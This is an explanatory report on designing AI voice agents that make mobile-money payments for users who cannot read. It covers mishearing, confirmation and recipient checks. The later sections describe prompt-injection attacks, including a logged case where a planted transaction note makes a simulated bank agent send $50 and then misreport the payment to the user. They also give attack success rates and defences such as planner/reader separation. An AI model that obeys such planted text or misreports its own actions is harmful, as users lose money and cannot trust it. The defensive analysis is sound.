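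African languages are harder still, though they vary widely. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), also from Intron Health, tested five systems on unscripted speech. Intron's own model did best overall, with a word error rate of 20.3 percent in sentences containing numbers and 23.1 percent in sentences containing names. These rates cover every word in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong. On financial topics, its rate was 9.3 percent in Kinyarwanda, 13.8 percent in Swahili, 30.2 percent in Amharic and 59.4 percent in Fulani. The topic figures are rough, because software assigned the topics and human checkers agreed with fewer than half of its labels.

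The trader has an advantage in speaking Swahili, for which the three best systems had error rates between 7 and 8 percent across all topics. But if each of her seven words independently had a 7 percent chance of being wrong, the sentence would contain at least one error 40 percent of the time. The real share is probably lower because errors cluster in bad recordings. Many errors would also do no harm, such as missing the word "my", but the agent needs to get "five" and "sister" right.

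Speech recognition is similarly uneven within India. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on telephone conversations from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages, and accepted alternative spellings as correct. The most accurate system overall got 5 percent of words wrong in Hindi and 24.8 percent in Maithili. Accuracy was also lower on short recordings, and a payment order or a "yes" is short. Amazon's error rate was 10.5 percent on clips of more than five seconds and 18.7 percent on clips of less than two.

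Error rates were highest for people who had moved. Speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, faced error rates of 55 to 65 percent when they spoke from Tamil Nadu in the south. Migrants are among the people most likely to send money home, so a system with an adequate national average could fail some of its most frequent customers. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps since the tests, but an operator would still need to measure its own service by language and region.

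### Amounts that sound right and are wrong

Numbers cause trouble partly because the rest of the sentence doesn't show which number the speaker meant. If a system transcribes "send money to my blister", the context suggests "sister", but nothing in "send fifteen thousand" shows that the speaker said "fifty". In Swahili, *sita* (six) and *tisa* (nine) differ only in the order of their consonants. Word error rate counts confusing them as one error, the same as leaving out "please".

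Large units can also cause errors. Indian speakers count in lakh, or hundreds of thousands, and often mix English words into their sentences. *The TTS–STT Flywheel* (Menta, 2026) tested how often systems recovered items such as amounts, addresses and brand names from Indian speech. Deepgram's commercial system recovered 48.5 percent of them in Hindi, 16 percent in Telugu and 2.5 percent in Tamil. Menta's adapted models recovered 34 percent in Hindi, 47 percent in Telugu and 54 percent in Tamil. On mixed-language items in Telugu, the open model Menta started from recovered none, and the adapted version recovered 37 percent.

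The test was small, with about 100 synthetic recordings per language, and Menta's company develops speech technology. The scoring was also strict. Menta gives the example of a system that wrote 200000 when the speaker had said "twenty lakh" (2,000,000) in Telugu words. The system was wrong by a factor of ten, but Menta, a specialist checking the output by eye, thought the values were identical and argues that the answer deserved credit.

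The same error can occur when the agent reads a draft aloud. While preparing recordings, Menta found that speech software had read the five-digit code 54235 as "five lakh forty-two thousand thirty-five". A user who relies on listening can't tell whether the draft is wrong or the software misread it. The operator should therefore test the spoken output separately, checking that it reads phone numbers digit by digit and amounts as amounts.

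Even a perfect transcript can give the wrong amount if the speaker and the software count in different units. In 2007 Ghana replaced 10,000 old cedis with one new cedi. A seller who still thinks in the old money may ask for "two hundred thousand" and expect 20 cedis. Taken literally, the request is 10,000 times too large, and the balance check would almost certainly stop it. The request is more dangerous if the seller leaves out "thousand" because everyone at the stall knows the price. The agent then drafts a transfer of 200 cedis, which is ten times too much but may well be within the payer's balance. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* includes Ghanaian speakers, but it tests transcription, so "two hundred" would count as correct.

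An agent could handle this by learning which unit a user means and comparing each amount with her past payments. It should not convert an amount without telling her, because an agent that divides by ten on a guess will eventually underpay someone who was owed the full 200 cedis. When both readings are plausible, it has to ask her, using something she can picture, such as the notes she would hand over.

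### Finding the right account

The trader said "my sister", so the agent has to find the sister's phone number. It will usually look in the trader's contacts or past payments, which may include two sisters, or one sister with an old number and a new one. Ryt Bank instructs its model to ask when a recipient is ambiguous, but Chua, Tan and colleagues give no error rate for contacts who share a name.

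It would be safer to have ordinary code count the contacts that match a name. The model passes the name from the spoken request to a program, which looks up every match. If there is more than one, the agent must ask the user which person they mean. A language model given the whole contact list might instead choose the sister the user pays most often. That choice would usually be right, and the user would get used to it.

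A contact list also helps when speech recognition handles names poorly, because picking the nearest of 80 known names is easier than spelling any name in the country. But if the trader asks to pay Halima, who is not on the list, a program that always picks the nearest name will choose an existing contact, such as Salima. The match therefore needs a minimum quality, below which the agent treats the recipient as unknown. Matching also fails when the transcribed name and the saved name are in different scripts, and Menta found that an unadapted version of Whisper often wrote Telugu speech in the script of another language.

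None of this proves that the number still belongs to the sister. The agent can confirm that only by checking the name registered with the provider. Brazil has made these names more reliable by requiring, since July 2025, that the data attached to a Pix key match the federal tax register. The rule is meant to stop fraudsters from giving a key a name that looks more trustworthy.

Sending a picture instead of speaking appeals to people who find typing hard. A photographed bill may contain the exact account number, but it may also contain a customer number, a helpline number, and totals for both last month and this month, so the agent has to choose among them. Neither the Ryt Bank paper nor the Brazilian companies report how often their agents choose wrongly. A picture can also contain text that an outsider planted to steer the agent. If the bill has a barcode or QR code, the agent should decode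 it with ordinary software and use the language model's reading of the page only for comparison, because these codes usually have a built-in check that exposes a misread digit.

### Why code should carry the exact fields

Once the agent has the right number, it must not change it. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model copies a number by generating the digits again, one piece at a time, and each time there is a small chance that a digit comes out wrong. Suppose a model copied account numbers correctly 999 times in 1,000. If four models in turn rewrote each number, about 4 in 1,000 would arrive wrong, or some 320 transactions a month at Ryt Bank's volume.

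*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a system, developed with Mastercard's help, that divides the work among several models. The first model receives the request and passes it to one of two supervisor models, one for cards and one for payments. That supervisor chooses the procedure, a third model decides whether to start it, and a fourth summarises the result.

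Their design keeps the sensitive details out of this chain. When the system needs a card number, it pauses and asks the user. Code checks the answer and stores it in a state variable, a named slot in the program's memory. Every later step reads the number from that slot, so the models decide which procedure to run but don't have to repeat the number.

The test used 1,000 requests, a quarter of them unrelated to payments, and simulated all the transactions. GPT-4.1, which PicPay has also used for its assistant according to ABES, the Brazilian software association, completed all 250 payment requests. The best open model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, completed 95.6 percent, and a small Llama model completed 4 percent. When the weakest models failed, it was mostly because they never started the procedure, which is annoying for the user but doesn't lose her any money. The choice of model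 still matters a great deal for a low-cost service intended to run on a small model.

Code preserves a wrong number as faithfully as a right one, so the number has to be correct when it is stored. Chua, Huang and Wang's claim that the stored information can never be tampered with or hallucinated is therefore too strong. Card numbers are easier to check at that point because the last digit is computed from the others. The system's Luhn check catches any single wrong digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits. Phone numbers have no such check digit, so a mobile money user who gets one digit wrong has usually given somebody else's valid number.

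Under Ryt Bank's published instructions, the model writes the payment fields and a separate message to the customer. On a screen, the customer also sees a structured preview of the payment. A voice service that read out only the model's message could announce 5,000 shillings while the record contained 50,000. Code should therefore build the spoken confirmation by inserting the stored fields into a fixed sentence, then send those same fields to the provider once the user approves. If she changes any detail, her earlier approval no longer counts.

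### The payment that goes out twice

Suppose the draft is right and the trader approves it. The agent sends the order and the provider moves the money, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as an order that never got through. If it sends the order again, the provider pays the sister twice, for a total of 10,000 shillings. This situation is common on the poor networks that most of the Ugandan respondents reported.

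Payment engineers usually prevent duplicate transfers with an idempotency key. When the user approves a draft, code creates a unique reference for that payment and sends it with every attempt. The provider records each reference it processes. If the same one arrives again, the provider moves no money and returns the result of the first attempt, so the agent can retry any number of times without paying twice.

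For this to work, code has to create the reference before the first attempt and save it where a crash won't erase it. If the agent makes a new reference for each attempt, or lets the language model invent one, the provider will treat a retry as a separate payment. If a provider doesn't accept such references, the agent should look up the status of the first order before sending another. Until it has an answer, it should tell the user that it can't yet confirm whether the payment went through, because saying that the payment failed would invite her to order it again.

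If the receipt is slow, the trader will probably repeat her request, and the agent will treat it as a new payment with a new reference, which is technically correct. Only the history shows that she approved the same amount to the same person four minutes earlier. Ryt Bank's agent discards the conversation and the extracted fields when a session ends. This protects privacy, but it means the agent has to check for repeats against the bank's own transaction records. The agent can't just refuse a repeated request, because people do sometimes send the same sum twice. It has to tell her that 5,000 shillings already went to her sister, or may have, and ask whether she wants to send another 5,000.

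## How can the agent make sure the user means this payment?

Only the user can catch a plausible mistake in a draft payment, so the agent has to ask her to check it. Kenyan payment services already do this. In a survey there by Blackmon and colleagues, 89 percent of people said they had to complete an extra verification step before sending money to a new phone number. Yet 80 percent of payment users had at some time sent money to a wrong number.

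This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the step often fails. "At some time" covers a customer's whole history, including payments made before the step existed. The survey also counts people rather than payments. Someone who makes two transfers a week for ten years has an 80 percent chance of making at least one wrong payment even if only about one transfer in 650 is wrong. Nobody counted the wrong payments that the step stopped.

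More recent figures are lower but still high. Ten percent of respondents had lost money in the past year for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging, mostly by sending it to a wrong number. In a 2021 phone survey, 35 percent had sent money to a wrong number within a year, though some of them presumably got it back. It is unclear how often people recover the money, because the 2025 report gives the share who could not as 68 percent in its summary and 32 percent on a later page.

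### What a "yes" can show

When the trader says "yes," the agent could take it as evidence that the account holder is present, heard the draft, understood it, and wants this payment.

A user may say yes to a payment without hearing the details, understanding them or agreeing freely. A market seller may be talking to a customer while the agent reads out the amount, and say yes without hearing it. She may hear every word but not realise that the fee is added to the amount. She may understand the payment but approve it only because a relative is pressuring her. A PIN is evidence only that the account holder is present, and weak evidence of that, because many people share theirs.

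If a fraudster has tricked the user, she will still pass all four tests, because she really wants to pay. Confirmation mainly protects her against the agent's mistakes and her own slips.

### The name on the provider's register

The best available check on the recipient's number is for the provider to show the sender the name registered to it before any money moves. If the trader expects her sister's name but sees "Peter Otieno", she can cancel the payment.

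Showing the recipient's registered name in writing doesn't help a user who can't read it, and even a name read aloud doesn't reveal a wrong amount. Users may also not recognize the name, because they know the recipient by a nickname, a married name or the name of a shop. The most awkward problem is that some people use a SIM card registered to somebody else, so a correct number can bring up a stranger's name.

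Suppose users make 10,000 payments to new recipients, 100 of them to wrong numbers, and 10 percent of recipients have a SIM card in another person's name, as in the Kenyan survey. All 100 wrong payments bring up an unexpected name, but so do 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only one unexpected name in 11 comes from a mistake. At the Ugandan rate of 36 percent, the figure is one in 37. Users who keep seeing unexpected names on correct payments will learn to ignore them.

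The agent can avoid most of these false alarms on repeat payments. Once the sister has confirmed by phone that a first payment arrived, code can store the registered name alongside her contact, even if it is her husband's. Before each later payment, code compares the stored name with the current one and interrupts the trader only if they differ. The trader doesn't have to read anything for this check, which also detects when the phone company has reassigned the number.

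For a new recipient, the agent should ask the trader for the name before revealing it. The Tanzanian customer did the same when he or she waited for the cash agent to read the name off the screen. A distracted trader can agree without checking if the agent reads out "Grace Wanjiru" and asks whether that is right, so the agent should ask for her sister's full name instead, which she has to supply herself.

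### Drafts she can hear and see

The most direct evidence on how people who can't read cope with a payment interface is old. In *A Comparison of Mobile Money-Transfer UIs for Non-Literate and Semi-Literate Users* (2009), Medhi, Gautama and Toyama tested 58 people from slum communities in Bangalore who could read isolated words at most. Participants were told that a sibling in another town urgently needed 400 rupees, and each tried to send the money with one of three systems: a text menu, a spoken dialogue, or drawings with recorded instructions.

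None of the 20 people who used the text menu finished the task, even with a lot of prompting. Thirteen of 18 finished with voice alone, and all 20 finished with drawings and voice. Those who finished with voice alone took an average of 5.2 minutes and needed 3.8 prompts, compared with 12.9 minutes and 13.6 prompts with drawings and voice.

The comparison favored both of the successful systems. A researcher secretly operated the spoken dialogue, so it made no recognition errors, and the group with drawings also watched a video that acted out how the service worked. More importantly for confirmation, Medhi and colleagues measured whether people could complete a correct payment but did not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

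Reading the draft payment aloud is still the obvious place to start for a user who can't read. It takes several seconds per payment and fails if the market is noisy or the speech software misreads a figure. It can also fail if the agent counts a polite "yes" as approval. Some of the people who didn't finish the task by voice thought the recording was a real person and kept answering "Yes Sir".

Practice seems to help. All seven people who had used voice services before finished the task, compared with six of the 11 who had not. In a pilot reported in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021), five users with low literacy tried a Hindi voice assistant for farming questions, and all needed two or three attempts to succeed. An operator could let new users rehearse with pretend money, including one incorrect draft payment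 that they have to refuse.

Speaking amounts aloud in public is also a problem because users fear robbery. In the Kenyan trial reported in *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues, 2024), one participant disliked even voice identification, which only requires a standard phrase, for fear of having to "shout around people". The agent should therefore also work with the phone held to the ear.

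#### Faces and recorded names

A phone with a screen can show the recipient's photograph. On any phone, the agent can play back the trader's own recording of "my sister Grace", so speech software doesn't mangle the name. Medhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people understood drawings better than photographs. That makes sense for an idea such as "send money", but the trader needs a photograph to see which sister will receive it.

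A photograph or recording can help the trader notice that the agent picked the wrong contact, but not that the contact has the wrong number. She attached her sister's photograph to a phone number, and the agent will keep showing it even if that number now belongs to a stranger or was wrong from the start. Seeing her sister's face, she may take it as proof that the payment is going to the right person.

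#### Amounts as banknotes

The trader counts cash all day, so the agent can show her a picture of five 1,000-shilling notes, which means more to her than a row of digits. Five notes are also easy to tell from fifty, whereas 5,000 and 50,000 differ by only one zero. In speech, the agent can say "five notes of a thousand".

The screen should also show the amount in figures. In interviews that Medhi and colleagues held in four countries, almost everyone could pick out the numbers on a text receipt and knew what they meant, even when they couldn't read the words. Pictures of banknotes work less well for a large sum, which takes too many notes, or for 1,350 shillings, which takes several kinds of note and some coins. The pictures may be better than figures for catching errors, but an operator would have to test that.

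### Questions that "yes" does not answer

The agent can ask the trader to say back the name and the amount instead of asking her to agree. Pilots repeat instructions from air traffic control in the same way. "Yes Sir" is then not enough to confirm the payment, and she can't repeat the details if she didn't hear the draft.

She could still repeat the sounds without taking them in, as people do with a phone number they have just heard. The agent should instead ask before reading her the draft. Her answer is then a second, separate statement of what she wants, and code can compare it with the stored record. If the software misheard one amount in 50 and its errors were independent, it would mishear both statements only once in 2,500 payments, but the errors aren't independent because her accent, the noise and the similar-sounding words stay the same. A second question should therefore ask for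 the amount in another form, such as the number of notes.

The agent has to be strict about amounts when it compares the user's words with the draft payment. If the software listens for "fifty" because that is the amount in the draft, it may accept "fifteen". The agent needs to be more tolerant with names, but when a match is doubtful, it should always ask another question instead of paying.

Say-back takes longer than a yes and can feel like a school test, so the wording matters. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) found that users tended to blame themselves when a voice assistant misread an ambiguous request. A user who thinks the confusion is her fault may not object to the result. Saying "I may have heard you wrong" places the fault with the agent, where it usually belongs, and makes it easier for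 her to correct the draft.

The agent can ask an open question, such as "who is this for?", whose answer isn't in the draft. If the trader says "my sister" and the agent has drafted a payment to a supplier with a similar name, her answer reveals the mistake. For a new recipient, code has little to compare the answer with, so the question mainly makes her stop and think. The question is also intrusive. A user may have good reasons not to say whom she is paying where her customers can hear, and if the agent insists, she may start making up answers.

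### Bringing in a second phone or a second person

Some cash agents in Kenya already check a withdrawal through a second channel. One agent told Sowon and colleagues that when a stranger comes to collect a customer's cash, he phones the customer and asks for the name and identity number of the person they sent. The customer has to supply these details rather than just say yes, and does so on a line that the stranger doesn't control.

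The trial by Sowon and colleagues formalised this sort of check, mainly to keep customers' personal data away from cash agents. A customer proves her identity to the provider with her fingerprint, face or voice. She enters the withdrawal and her PIN, and the provider sends the same one-time code to her phone and the cash agent's. The cash agent checks that the codes match and hands over the money. In the version for relatives, the account holder proves her identity at home and names a collector, who uses their own phone and PIN at the shop.

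Thirty-two users acted this out with paper screens, and 15 cash agents watched a demonstration. Both groups preferred it to the current process, and almost all the users thought the code added security. But matching codes prove only that two phones belong to the same transaction. The prompts were in text, and the researchers excluded one person who failed a reading test, so the trial can't show how well the method works for people who can't read.

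For a transfer, the second channel could be an automatic call from the provider that reads out the order as the provider received it. This would catch an AI agent that told the user one thing and sent the provider another. The call would add little protection if it went to the same shared phone, and none after a SIM swap. It would also train users to expect calls from the provider about their payments, and fraudsters fake such calls. The trader should therefore start the call herself by dialling a number she already knows.

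A trusted relative can check the parts of a payment that the user cannot. Most people who send someone to collect their cash hand over their phone and PIN or other personal details, and one user changed her PIN afterwards. An AI agent could instead send the draft payment to the relative's phone and let the relative refuse it, but not change it or start a payment. This check takes time, requires the relative to have a phone, and could let a controlling husband veto his wife's spending. The user has to be able to choose the relative and remove them without their consent.

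### Why people approve without checking

If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, a user who approves everything without listening is right 99 times in 100 and saves a few seconds each time, so she learns that the confirmation question doesn't matter. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

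Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, but these caveats don't easily explain why refusals declined over a session.

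Programmers who tire of approval requests often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent approve its own actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A long run of approvals from the trader is therefore weak evidence of what she wants.

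*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday payments. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these extras. Twelve of them approved unrequested travel insurance for $12, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have liked the offer, and the money wasn't real. But participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs that Yan compared, including one that blocked much less, so users' feeling in control doesn't prove that the confirmation works.

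The content of the request makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given earlier. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
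|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With only 20 people per group, the gap between the last two rows could be chance. The gap between a short description and a stated consequence is much larger, though stating the consequence doubled the time taken and led people to refuse a few more harmless actions. For the trader, stating the consequence means telling her who will have her money, how much will leave her account, and that she may not get it back.

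Everyone in these studies could read the requests. Listening is slower than reading and leaves nothing to look back at, so a user who only hears the draft may tire sooner. The agent should ask a short question for routine payments and save longer ones for new recipients and unusual amounts, so that the trader doesn't hear the same long question 30 times a day.

### Taking the words from the record

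Code should build the confirmation question from the stored payment fields, rather than leaving the wording to the language model. A model that has recorded the wrong amount may still describe the payment as the trader requested it, because her request is still in its context. She will then approve the wrong payment, however carefully she listens.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much the source of an action's description matters by having 15 language models approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. The models caught 30 percent of harmful actions when they saw the agent's own description, and 98 percent when they saw one that trusted code had built from the action. They also refused 16 percent of harmless actions that looked suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The results show that a wrong description makes harmful actions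 much harder for an approver to catch, but they don't measure how often people would catch them, because the approvers were all software.

European payment rules have a similar principle for remote payments, called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A PIN has no such link, since the same four digits approve any payment. The European rule assumes that the payer can read the screen, so for the trader, the operator has to meet the same standard by having the amount and registered name read aloud from the record that the provider will receive.

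### How much the catch rate matters

If a share *e* of drafts is wrong and users catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the share of drafts that become wrong payments is *e*(1 − *c*). For example, if *e* is 1 percent, 100 of 10,000 drafts are wrong. Of those, 10 go through if users catch 90 percent, and 70 go through if users catch 30 percent.

If users catch only 30 percent of wrong drafts, the operator would have to cut its rate of wrong drafts from 1 percent to about 0.14 percent to reach the same 10 wrong payments per 10,000. Reducing the model's error rate sevenfold may well be harder than asking users a better question.

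None of the studies above measured *c* for misheard payments, but their results suggest a rough range. If users caught wrong payments at the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers, 86 of the 100 would go through. About 40 would go through at Yan's rate of 59.6 percent, and 24 at the 75.8 percent rate of the best group in the study by Hossain and colleagues. An operator should not assume a catch rate of 90 percent without a test, because that is higher than any of these rates and the agent's users have a harder time checking than the people in those studies.

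A single average can also hide which errors get through. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong drafts have a wrong amount and 40 have a stranger's number under the right name. If users catch 80 percent of the wrong amounts but only 10 percent of the wrong numbers, 12 payments with wrong amounts and 36 with wrong numbers go through. Better pictures of banknotes could prevent at most 12 of those 48 wrong payments, while a check against the register could prevent most of the other 36.

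Asking users to confirm also stops some payments they want to make. If they refuse 5 percent of the 9,900 correct drafts, they have to start 495 payments again, and each restart leaves them less patient.

### The trader confirms a payment

Suppose the trader has two numbers saved for her sister. The phone company has given the old one to a stranger, and the trader has never sent money to the new one. The market is loud, and the software transcribes her *elfu tano* (five thousand) as *elfu tatu* (three thousand). In English, the conversation could go like this.

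A user holding her phone to her ear says, "Send five thousand shillings to my sister." The software finds two numbers for her sister and wrongly records the amount as 3,000. Without suggesting a name or amount, the agent asks, "What is your sister's full name, and how much should she get?"

"Grace Wanjiru," she answers. "Five thousand."

Code looks up both numbers in the provider's register. One belongs to Peter Otieno and the other to Grace Wanjiru, so the code selects Grace's. The amounts don't match, so the agent says, "I found Grace Wanjiru's number, but I may have heard the amount wrong. How many thousand-shilling notes should she get?"

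"Five notes."

The code discards the old draft, writes a new one and inserts its details into a fixed script. If the fee is 60 shillings, the user hears: "Grace Wanjiru will get 5,000 shillings, which is five notes of a thousand. The fee is 60 shillings, so 5,060 shillings will leave your account. If this is wrong, I may not be able to get the money back. To pay, say 'send'. To change something, tell me what is wrong."

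A customer holds up a bag of onions and asks the price. "Yes, yes," says the trader, to one of them.

"I have not sent anything," the agent replies. "To pay Grace Wanjiru 5,000 shillings, say 'send'."

"Send."

The provider's own prompt now asks for her PIN. She types it by the position of the keys, and the agent never receives it. When the provider reports that the transfer is complete, code reads out the details from that report: "Grace Wanjiru has 5,000 shillings from you. The fee was 60 shillings." If the trader had put the phone down to serve her customer instead, the draft would have expired after a minute and the money would have stayed in her account.

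## How can an outsider manipulate the agent?

An outsider can plant text, sound or images in material that the agent handles, and the agent follows them as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent's questions to the trader guard against mishearing, but they protect less against prompt injection because the trader can do everything right and still lose money.

### Orders and data in one stream

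A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a payment agent, the sequence contains the operator's rules, the user's request and anything the agent has looked up, such as the user's recent transactions. The model uses the whole sequence to choose its next step. Labels show who supplied each part, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the operator and the user. But the labels are also tokens, and training makes the model likely to follow them without guaranteeing that it will.

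A mobile money menu separates instructions from data more firmly than a language model does. When it displays a recipient's name, it copies the characters to the screen, and no choice of name can make it send money. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the weakness of language models to an older one. Computers store programs and data in the same memory, and attackers have long exploited software that confuses the two.

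The paper also includes the log of an attack on a simulated bank. The user asks how much she spent in March 2022, and the agent fetches her last 100 transactions. One record contains a note written to look like a message from the account holder, telling the agent to make a payment before answering her. The agent sends $50 to the account number in the note. It then tells her that the payment for her music subscription went through, as though she had asked for it.

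The attacker needed no password, and the bank received a valid order from the customer's own agent. In a second log, the same user asks the same question, but a separate policy check blocks the payment because it doesn't allow transfers during a question about spending. The agent then goes back to adding up her March spending.

### Where the words get in

Mao and colleagues list transaction notes, data feeds, tools and messages from other AI agents among the channels an outsider can use to manipulate an agent. An agent that accepts speech and images has several more.

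| Channel | What an outsider controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Note on an incoming payment | The note, and sometimes the sender's displayed name | A question about the balance ends in a transfer |
| Forwarded message | The whole text | The agent treats a stranger's words as the user's order |
| Photographed bill | Everything printed on it | The agent pays the thief's account instead of the biller's |
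| Voices nearby | Whatever the microphone picks up | A bystander or a radio supplies the amount, or the word "send" |
| Merchant's page | The product descriptions | The merchant's goods come first, whatever they cost |
| Another AI agent | Its messages | The agent accepts a false invoice or passes the attack on |
| Call to the service | The caller's voice | The service accepts a stranger as the account holder |

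Jota's customers can pay by forwarding messages. These messages are hard to handle because the user sends them but a stranger may have written them. The agent should take the forwarding as a sign that the user wants help with the message, and treat all the text inside it as the stranger's words.

Many agents also keep a memory of earlier conversations, and Mao and colleagues warn that text an attacker plants in that memory can influence decisions in later sessions. For example, a note on a small incoming payment could lead the agent to save a new number for the trader's sister. If the trader asked to pay her sister three weeks later, the money would go to the attacker, and nothing in that conversation would look unusual.

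### When the agent does the reading

A user who reads well may notice some of this manipulation without relying on the agent. She might see a strange sentence at the bottom of the bill, or a $50 payment in a chat that was supposed to be about March. But attackers can hide text from people by making it pale or tiny.

The trader has no such chance, because she learns what the bill says by asking the agent, which may have been manipulated by text planted in the bill. If that text also tells the agent to leave it out of the summary, the bill will sound ordinary to her. The same goes for the receipt if the agent reads it to her.

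Even if an outsider has manipulated the agent, a confirmation built by code from the stored payment fields would give the user the attacker's registered name and the real amount. This works only if the agent has to ask her before it pays. She also needs a way to hear her balance and recent payments without going through the language model, such as a recorded-voice line run by the provider.

### How often the attacks work

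Zhang and colleagues compared their own defence, AgentSandbox, with several simpler ones. AgentSandbox starts a new, temporary agent for each task and gives it only the information and tools that the task needs. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. They ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the rates for the banking tasks are out of date.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
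|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 87.5% |
| Marking off the user's request with special characters | 36.8% | 87.5% |
| Repeating the user's request after each lookup | 32.6% | 100% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 15.3% | 68.8% |
| Stopping whenever a detector suspects an attack | 0% | 37.5% |
| AgentSandbox | 5.6% | 87.5% |

The completion rates are all multiples of 6.25 percent, which suggests that the test used only 16 ordinary banking tasks, so one task changes a rate by about six points. Even with so few tasks, the trade-off is clear, since the detector stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless by ending the whole task as soon as it suspected an attack. All the attacks followed one pattern, and an attacker who knew about a particular defence could write an attack to get past it.

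Models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's September system card, notes a further improvement against planted instructions. It also identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. The note in the banking example was such a claim.

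An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. An attack hidden in a payment note or bill would reach the agent through tools and outside content.

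Repeated attempts also make an outsider more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in one setting from a system card Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have been enough to pass 80 percent without safeguards. So some targets withstood repeated attempts, while others failed when the attack was varied.

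An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many users. Suppose he sends one cent, with a planted note, to each of 50,000 users on a system that charges no transfer fee. That costs him $500. If each agent that follows the note sends him $50, he breaks even when one in 5,000 does so. If one in 1,000 does, he collects $2,500, so an agent that resists 99.9 percent of attacks would still be worth attacking. The operator therefore needs defences that work even when the model follows the planted text.

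### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and extends it.

The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second model, the reader, processes bills, notes and messages, but has no tools and can't send anything. It returns only specific items, such as a name or an amount. Ordinary code runs the plan and labels each item with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the code checks those labels against a set of rules.

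If the trader says "pay the onion bill", the planner might write four steps: get the amount from the photo, find the supplier's saved number, ask the trader to confirm, and pay. Text printed on the bill cannot add a fifth step, because the planner never receives that text. But it can still make the reader return 9,000 shillings instead of 900. CaMeL needs the labels because separating the planner from the reader does not protect the values used in the plan.

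In the work of Nikolaou and colleagues, one rule bars the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. A value calculated from several others is trusted only as much as the least trusted of them, so half of an untrusted total is also untrusted. Their software checks the whole plan against such rules before the first action. If a possible path breaks a rule, the software sends that path back to the planner, which then has to produce a new plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

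Mao and colleagues rate formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system obeys a rule, as infeasible for financial agents. Nobody can prove what a large language model will do with every possible bill. A short plan can still be verified, because it has few enough paths for a computer to examine them all.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defense stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, while the agent did its tasks about as well as before. That result depends on the user's own request being trustworthy. When a market trader speaks to the agent on her phone, the speech software may also transcribe a customer's voice or a radio advertisement. If the software labels all of it as her request, an outsider's words go straight to the planner. A button that she holds down while speaking would shut out most of this, but not the voice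 of someone standing next to her.

### Recipients the agent may pay

The rule against untrusted recipients fits how the trader pays people. She names her sister or a supplier, and code finds the number in her saved contacts. A number that appears only in a message, a photo or a web page never goes directly into a payment.

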